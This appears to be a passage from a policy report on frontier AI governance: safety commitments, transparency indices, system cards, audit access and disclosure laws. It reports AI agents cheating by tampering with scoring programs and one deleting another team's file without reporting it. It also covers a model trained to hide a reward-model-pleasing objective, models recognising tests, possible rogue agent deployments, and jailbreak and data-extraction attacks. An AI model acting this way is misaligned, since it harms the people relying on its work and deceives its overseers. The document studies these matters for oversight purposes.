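The commitments that 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more exact. The signatories included Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added others by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France that month. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes a sequence of steps:

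1. Assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carried this out, except for details that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They would explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in testing.

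### Frontier AI frameworks

A frontier AI framework applies these steps to one company's models. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and laws in California and elsewhere now require some developers to have one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes its *AI Safety Index* twice a year. A 2026 edition found frameworks at five of the nine companies it examined. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had none by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline they had agreed to in Seoul.

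A published framework also lets outsiders notice when a company departs from it. In August 2025 xAI set a rule that its models should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when put under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card gave a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued in the card that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that people would use it for programming, not as a general assistant. This is a weak defence for a tool that works on its own, since a programmer has to trust its report that the code passed the tests.

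Readers could spot the breach only because xAI had written down a number, which few companies do. The institute's reviewers complained that most thresholds in the frameworks were not quantitative, which left it unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also noted that OpenAI's leadership could overrule its Safety Advisory Group. A company can hardly break its framework if the threshold is vague and it can make exceptions, so the companies that get embarrassed are mainly those that make checkable promises.

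### Why silence should give weak firms away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument for voluntary disclosure in 1981. It assumes that firms know how good their products are, that buyers do not, and that a firm can prove its quality or say nothing but cannot lie. The best firm will disclose, because buyers would otherwise assume it was average. The average quality of the silent firms then falls, so the next-best firm also gains by disclosing. This continues until only the worst firm is silent, and buyers correctly treat silence as a sign of poor quality. The argument implies that no disclosure law is necessary.

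The argument changes if disclosure costs something. Suppose that safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay a firm what they believe its quality to be, and that disclosure costs 20. Buyers value a silent firm at the average of all the silent firms. If nobody discloses, that average is 50, so every firm above 70 gains by disclosing. The rest then average 35, so firms above 55 disclose too, and the average falls again. The process stops at the quality *t* where a firm does equally well either way:

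t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

Firms above 40 disclose, and the rest stay silent and receive 20. A firm at 60 keeps 40 after paying 20 to disclose, twice what it would get by staying silent. A firm at 30 would keep only 10, so it stays silent, and buyers cannot tell it from a firm at 5. The threshold is always twice the cost of disclosure, so nobody discloses when the cost is 50 or more. For a frontier developer, that cost includes testing, the help disclosure gives competitors and attackers, and the evidence it provides for future lawsuits.

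Claims that buyers cannot verify weaken the result further. Suppose that only half the buyers can check a safety claim. The others know that any firm can publish a flattering report, so they ignore reports and value every firm at 50. Disclosure now affects what only half the buyers will pay:

½ × (t − t/2) = 20, so t = 80

Only the top fifth of firms disclose. If 40 percent of buyers or fewer can check, no firms disclose. The outcome is even worse if buyers believe claims they cannot check, because a firm at 10 can then claim to be at 90 and an honest firm gains nothing from good results.

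Buyers also learn less from a firm's silence when it may have no results to hide. Suppose half the firms have never tested their products and buyers do not know which. Even if disclosure is free and buyers can check every claim, tested firms that scored below about 41 will stay silent, because buyers may take them for untested firms, whose average quality is 50.

### The transparency index, 2023 to 2025

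If competition worked as Grossman and Milgrom described, disclosure should spread as buyers learn to distrust companies that don't disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest record against which to check that prediction. In each edition, researchers scored companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

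| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers gathered public documents; companies could contest the scores | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered documents on the other six | 40.7 | 95 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was intended to make companies more open as well as to measure their openness. The 2024 edition suggests that asking companies for information leads them to disclose more. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and for three of them it accounted for about half their points. The request for a report, which did not come from customers, was therefore responsible for part of the increase.

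Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes stricter criteria for 2025, which may account for part of that year's fall in scores, but some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training. It did not in 2025, even though its overall score of 66 was far above its 2023 score of 25. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. From 2024 to 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29.

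Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. Information on use matters most to anyone estimating how often a deployed system causes harm. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, has since reported that the leading companies made significant progress in sharing usage data but only moderate progress in reporting incidents. It rated other companies' progress on both as limited.

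The index measures what companies publish, so a company can score well without being safe. For instance, one indicator measures whether the developer discloses its risk thresholds, but not whether they are strict. As worded, a limit of 50 percent on dishonesty could earn the same point as a limit of 1 percent. The index therefore cannot show whether the companies that disclose most are also the safest, as the economic theory predicts. It does show that large companies can still withhold information after years of public comparison.

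### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke the company's public promises. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it had already run safety tests, although it had opened the model to all free users within days. It published a six-page card in April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate".

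On 28 April, Google added to the card that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. A longer report followed in late June. In August, a group of British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune (2025).

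Google can arguably defend its timing, because neither the White House fact sheet nor the Seoul text says when a report must appear. The complaint about testers is stronger, because the Seoul signatories had promised to explain what part governments and other outsiders played, and Google took months to give even a general answer.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4, which it promoted as a leading model, also without a system card (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for the omission. Samuel Marks of Anthropic conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser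 to xAI, said it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities.

The critics worked for xAI's competitors, and Hendrycks may well have been right. But without a card, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had tested Grok 4 and disliked the results, tested it and liked them, or barely tested it. Not all buyers assumed the worst. The Pentagon, which is large enough to demand its own tests, later put a version of Grok on GenAI.mil, so xAI could win that contract without telling smaller customers anything.

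xAI began publishing cards the following month, and by 2026 the largest developers usually released one with each major model. The gaps are now more often in what the cards cover. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external tests related to internal deployment, and its answer was that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use by staff. A card published on release day can therefore arrive well after the first deployment.

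### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, using only what companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

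Companies scored well on measures that help sell a product. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was 34 percent. The 92 percent score for marking AI-generated content is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically.

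The lowest average score, 17 percent, was for the commitment to secure model weights, on which 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of three indicators, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. This commitment matters a great deal where security is at stake, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

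A company that scores zero here may still protect its weights well. The companies had promised to secure them, not to publish how, and a detailed account could help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these points, but reply that each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without harm. A stronger conclusion is that public evidence is the wrong way to check this promise. Someone with confidential access would have to check it, and the White House appointed nobody.

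The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the rest, but they may have had safety teams and testing programmes before they signed. Voluntary promises do let companies try different methods before a legislature fixes one in law, and apply the same practice in several countries. However, outsiders can learn from these trials only if they know what each company did.

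### The AI Safety Index and the promise to pause

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge safety as well as openness. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. They used company documents, news reports, outside tests of the models and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the grades in the six areas on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

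| Company | Overall score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | F |

"Existential safety" here means a credible plan to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Every company did better at sharing information than at existential safety, so in the reviewers' opinion even the most open companies lack an adequate plan.

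These grades are expert opinions, and some of the indicators reflect the institute's own aims. Companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a statement it organised in 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. It could not assess spending on protecting model weights. Some of its evidence, such as benchmark results and records of harm, does not depend on companies' own accounts. But for internal practices, a low grade may mean poor safety or poor disclosure, and a company that exaggerates could get a better grade than one that admits a fault.

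Its finding about pauses is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's revised framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding.

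Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support the option of a pause if leading companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. This position has some logic, because if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take its customers and build the same dangerous model a few months later. Neither company has offered to go first, and their proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

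The four companies could have made the same argument about competitors in May 2024, when they all signed the Seoul commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, with no exception for what rivals do. But the same document lets signatories change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. A company can therefore argue that it has kept the Seoul commitments while withdrawing the one that would have burdened it most.

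## What outside researchers and auditors need to see, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders can check a developer's claims by testing its product as ordinary customers or by persuading the developer to open its records. People who test without permission need protection from legal action by the developer and from automatic account blocks. Auditors need access, time and the freedom to publish what they find, and so far developers have mostly decided how much of each auditors get.

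### Testing without an invitation

A researcher who wants to learn whether a chatbot will help someone write malware has to ask it for malware. Many developers' terms forbid such requests whatever the reason, and monitoring software cannot easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, so the researcher risks being banned. Copyright research can carry the same risk. The image generator Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film illustrator who had shown that it could reproduce frames from well-known films.

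American researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for racism or bad medical advice counts as security research.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and asked companies to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. A company offering the legal safe harbour would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A company offering the technical one would not close those researchers' accounts because of their research. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

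Criminals could claim to be researchers. This is a minor problem for the legal promise, which protects only people who meet its conditions, and a court can examine their conduct afterwards. It is a bigger problem for decisions about suspending accounts, because a developer may have only minutes to decide whether to cut off someone who seems to be building a weapon. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could explain each suspension and allow appeals. But vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions, and amateurs find many of the jailbreaks.

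### Reporting flaws that many models share

In 2023 researchers found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat the word "poem" forever, eventually produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, as they would have done with a software flaw. That worked because only one company was involved. The same year, Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to compute strings of nonsense text that made a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. To report a flaw like this, a researcher has to find the right contact at every affected developer, and the companies that build products on those models may never hear of it.

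*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a system for such cases:

1. The researcher fills in a standard form, giving the model version, the steps that reproduce the flaw, the policy it breaks, how severe it is and how often it occurs.
2. Each developer runs a disclosure programme that accepts reports of harmful behaviour as well as conventional security bugs, and protects people who follow its rules.
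3. A coordination centre passes the report to other companies whose systems may share the flaw.

How often the flaw occurs is an important part of the flaw report form. A faulty program usually fails the same way every time, whereas a model may give a dangerous answer to the same request only 3 times in 100. Without knowing the frequency, a developer that tries the request twice and sees nothing wrong might reject a correct report.

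These reports also take people time to review. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after receiving too many worthless submissions, many of them written by AI. A standard form makes reports easier to sort but also easier to generate, so a coordination centre would need enough staff to reproduce the flaws described in the serious ones.

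Developers have adopted parts of the plan. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover model safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. Since 2024, Anthropic has paid for "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat its safeguards across many different questions. OpenAI offered a similar bounty for biological risks in 2025, but only to vetted applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks and directed people to the product's feedback button. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour text for AI research that its clients can adopt.

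These programmes pay for reports of the flaws that developers already fear most. Someone who finds that a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, or misreads the alarms at a pumping station, may have only a general inbox to send the report to. The CERT Coordination Center accepts reports about AI software, but its expertise is in security bugs that a vendor can patch.

### What each kind of access can reveal

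A researcher working without the company's invitation has only black-box access, which means sending the system inputs and seeing its outputs. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need to see inside the model and to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company trained, tested and deployed it. When this extends to staff interviews and records of decisions, it amounts to access to the organisation as a whole.

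| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the replies | Failures, and how often they occur on the requests tried | Failures on requests nobody tried; abilities the model hides |
| White-box | Read internal activity, compute gradients, retrain a copy | Harmful abilities beneath a refusal; weaknesses to stronger attacks | How staff use the model; whether managers ignored warnings |
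| Organisational | Read training records, logs and test results; interview staff | Selective reporting, weak security, hurried decisions | Faults the company has not noticed or recorded |

Retraining a copy is especially useful when theft of the model's weights is a concern. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still have learned the chemistry, and a short round of further training can often remove the refusals. If the retrained copy then gives competent answers, the auditor knows what a thief could obtain, which ordinary requests to the original model might never reveal.

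An auditor can do all of this while the weights stay with the developer. The developer can run the auditor's code on its own servers and send back only the results, or let the auditor work at a secured computer on its premises. Casper and colleagues recommended such arrangements to reduce the risk of leaks. But the auditor then has to trust that the developer loaded the right model.

Organisational access reveals how a company produces its results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from accounting between audit and assurance. An audit mostly checks outcomes, while assurance also examines the processes behind them and can begin before a system is finished. The researchers wrote interview questions for everyone from managers to the people a system affects, and a rubric of good practice for each stage of development. They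 tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help. It found problems specific to each, and six experts judged it broadly sound. They did not try to measure whether good scores on the rubric lead to fewer failures, so this is still unknown.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Anthropic tested the value of access in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. During training, developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases at the user's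 expense, even some that it had encountered only in the documents. Further training taught it to conceal this objective when asked about it.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three worked out the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed.

One failure by one team is weak evidence, and the experiment does not separate the effect of access to the weights from that of access to the training data. The successful teams searched the training data and found the invented documents, which described the biases explicitly. There may be no such documents for a real fault. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor who finds nothing has to decide when to stop looking. In later tests, the researchers got the model to reveal more by having it write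 the user's side of the conversation, so a black-box team with more control over the conversation format might have done better.

### Trading access for data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit task in place of a human auditor. To see which resources could substitute for others, they varied how much of the target model's internal activity the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times.

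| Audit task | Systems tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal activity |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer |

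Simple arithmetic shows why the first task depends on the number of queries. Suppose an auditor checks whether a hiring program recommends men and women equally often, and the true rate for both is 50 percent. With *n* candidates from each group, the typical error in the measured gap is

√(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*) = √(0.5/*n*)

With 50 candidates from each group, this comes to 10 percentage points, enough to hide serious discrimination or suggest it where none exists. With 5,000 from each group, it is 1 point. Examining the program's internals adds little, because the gap is a property of its outputs.

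A probe with access to only the model's final prediction did no better than guessing at whether the developer had substituted answers, however many queries it had. A substituted answer is a genuine output of the model, so nothing in it looks wrong. Internal activity helped because it carries traces of the input that produced the answer, though a developer willing to fake that activity too would be harder to catch.

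The researchers scored lie detection by the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but no internal access, 0.92 with 100 conversations and a single internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and that layer. Each further layer added at most 0.01. The benefit of internal access also differed by model, since text alone gave 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model.

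Even a probe with a score of 0.98 would be hard to use in practice. It would catch roughly 93 percent of lies and wrongly flag roughly 7 percent of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, the probe would catch 93 of the 100 lies in 100,000 replies, but it would also flag about 7,000 honest replies. An auditor would have to read about 76 flagged replies, on average, to find each lie.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and for two of the models, scores on one kind of lie were near 0.5. More training data sometimes made performance on new kinds of lies worse, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of the examples. An auditor who validates a lie detector on staged lies should therefore expect it to miss some lies of other kinds.

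The experiment supports matching an auditor's access to the claim being tested. An auditor checking how often a model refuses plainly worded requests may need only a large number of queries, while one looking for deception by the model or the developer has a good reason to ask for internal access. The exact trade-offs between access and compute are less reliable. The small classifiers took only five inputs, and the main charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the results look better than they are. The experiment also measures compute by the size of the probe, which leaves out the far greater computation needed to run an AI agent through thousands of realistic tasks.

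### The 2026 proposal for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer as a whole, including models that only its staff use. Their proposal covers four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as faulty code or pursuit of the wrong goal; theft of models or user data; and social effects, such as addiction to chatbots. In each category, auditors would check the developer's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

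They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Basis of the audit | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly covers a particular system | Starting point for all frontier AI; matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information and covers risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
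| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

As the levels show, auditors cannot currently rule out that a determined company has deceived them about something important. A government department choosing office software may accept that risk, but one buying a system to defend a power grid might want to wait for AAL-3 or run its own tests.

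To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise information too sensitive for any of them to see, although the auditor would then need to check that system too. The public would get a redacted report, while directors, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text. The company could correct factual errors but not choose the conclusions.

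Because systems change so quickly, each finding would state the conditions under which it is valid and would expire once they were no longer met. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as management in depth, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between. This improves on an annual report, but it requires the auditor to have a permanent connection to the developer's systems, which hackers could target.

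Brundage and colleagues also propose accreditation for auditors and a body to oversee them, like the one that has supervised auditors of American companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Safe harbours would protect auditors who follow accepted practice, but would not excuse negligence. Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them when buying AI for defence or health care, and by requiring developers to carry insurance against AI risks.

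Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that already assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical obstacles but would probably also gain work from it. A larger problem is that the case for the proposal rests on experience in other industries and the known weaknesses of self-assessment. No one has yet compared audited and unaudited AI developers and found less harm among the audited ones.

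### METR's assessment of four developers

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they might escape human control. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess each developer as a whole for loss-of-control risk and combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR had already reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. For that review, Anthropic assembled the evidence and METR looked for holes in the argument, so Anthropic largely decided what was examined. Under the new plan, METR would build its own case from tests, real incidents and answers to its requests for information.

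In its 2026 pilot, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received confidential information about how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This does not mean that any had done so. Customers could not have reached this conclusion themselves, because it depended on unreleased models and on how well the companies monitored them.

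The companies took part voluntarily and kept the right to redact confidential information and to withdraw. Redaction is hard to avoid when a report might describe gaps in monitoring that an attacker, or a model trained on the published text, could use. The right to withdraw may influence an assessment even if no company uses it, since an assessor who hopes to repeat the exercise has a reason to keep every company willing to take part. Because the conclusions cover the industry as a whole, customers also cannot tell which company has the weakest controls. METR still saw far more than outsiders usually do. Goyal and colleagues note that in its later investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, METR could not query the main model involved.

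### What testing without cooperation can show

Some of the most useful comparisons between companies need no inside access. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks for dozens of models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them.

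| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. A hospital or utility that lets agents manage its servers would want to know about this behaviour, and the test results let it compare suppliers without relying on the suppliers' own tests.

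With so few repeats, chance may explain part of the gap between 0.8 and 4.1 percent, but it can't explain the gap between either figure and 62.8 percent. Two Google models differ almost eightfold, so buyers should look up the exact model instead of relying on the company's reputation. The ranking depends on Gray Swan's choice of scenarios and its definition of cheating.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data. Developers of hosted models may still see the questions in their logs, unless they have agreed not to keep records. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that models can recognise when they are being tested, and a model that does so may behave better than usual. The tracker cannot cover models that only a developer's staff use, and its results don't show why Gemini 3.8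 Flash cheats much more often than Gemini 4 Neon. Outside researchers would need Google's training records to answer that.

### Who pays, selects and publishes

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how strong an auditor's incentive to please a paying client can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, randomly placed about half of 473 factories under a different system. A central fund paid their auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned auditors to factories, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Under these rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

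The researchers changed payment, selection and checking together, so the result does not show which mattered most. It is also easier to remeasure smoke than to reassess a company's safety culture. But the experiment shows that the same profession can report much more honestly when audited firms no longer choose and pay their auditors.

AI developers still choose their own auditors, including the embedded evaluators that some have begun to invite in. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard evaluators say that they tread carefully so that developers will invite them again. Bauer-Kahan asked what they were leaving out to keep their contracts. This is second-hand testimony about unnamed evaluators, but it fits the evidence from Gujarat.

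In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people who said that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from serving two developers at once.

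Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could tell readers about large cuts. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October, within days of the strictest demands.

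Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their secrets, but a secret detail can also be evidence of risk. For instance, the method a developer uses to train a model to refuse may be what makes the refusals easy to remove. A neutral third party could settle disputed redactions under a deadline, and a note on the subject of each redaction would show readers what kind of information is missing.

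Auditors can have ties to developers beyond funding. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee moved to METR and that critics object to METR's links with the companies and with effective altruism, a movement concerned with large-scale risks. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but according to its website, several have given it access and tokens, the units of text developers use to measure model use. Supporters reply that people who have built frontier models are the best qualified to test them. Both points can be true, and a cooling-off period would address the conflict of interest but shrink an already small pool of experts.

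Outside that pool, many firms test AI for clients without covering what matters for security. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that evaluations often leave out how frequently a model writes vulnerable code and how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. Governments could employ testers directly. These officials would not depend on developers' fees, but they would answer to politicians. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

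### When firms decide whether they need an audit

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer can use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and continue to use the tool.

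The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human decisions. An employer whose recruiters glance at each application can therefore decide that the law does not apply, and does not have to disclose that decision.

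For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used hiring software, and others may have broken the law, but the researchers could not tell which. An employer could also commission an audit, dislike the result and then decide that the law had not required one. The published reports may therefore make hiring software in general look better than it is.

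The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, although applicants rarely know what software an employer uses. It received two complaints in the law's first two years, according to an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 such cases.

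There are far fewer frontier developers than New York employers, so a regulator could watch them more closely. But a developer can also decide that a new model is only a minor update, or that the rules don't cover a tool for its own staff. A law could require developers to file a signed explanation whenever they conclude that an audit duty does not apply. This would give the regulator a list of exemptions to check, which New York's inspectors never had.

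## The first disclosure laws for frontier AI developers, 2025 and 2026

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made the largest AI developers hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the law he signed a year later, SB 53, relies mainly on what developers publish about themselves. New York and Illinois then copied most of SB 53, and Illinois added annual audits like those in SB 1047. Over the same period the European Union wrote rules that require more of developers but make less information public.

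### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. They would also have needed to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that supplied computing power for training and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the developers.

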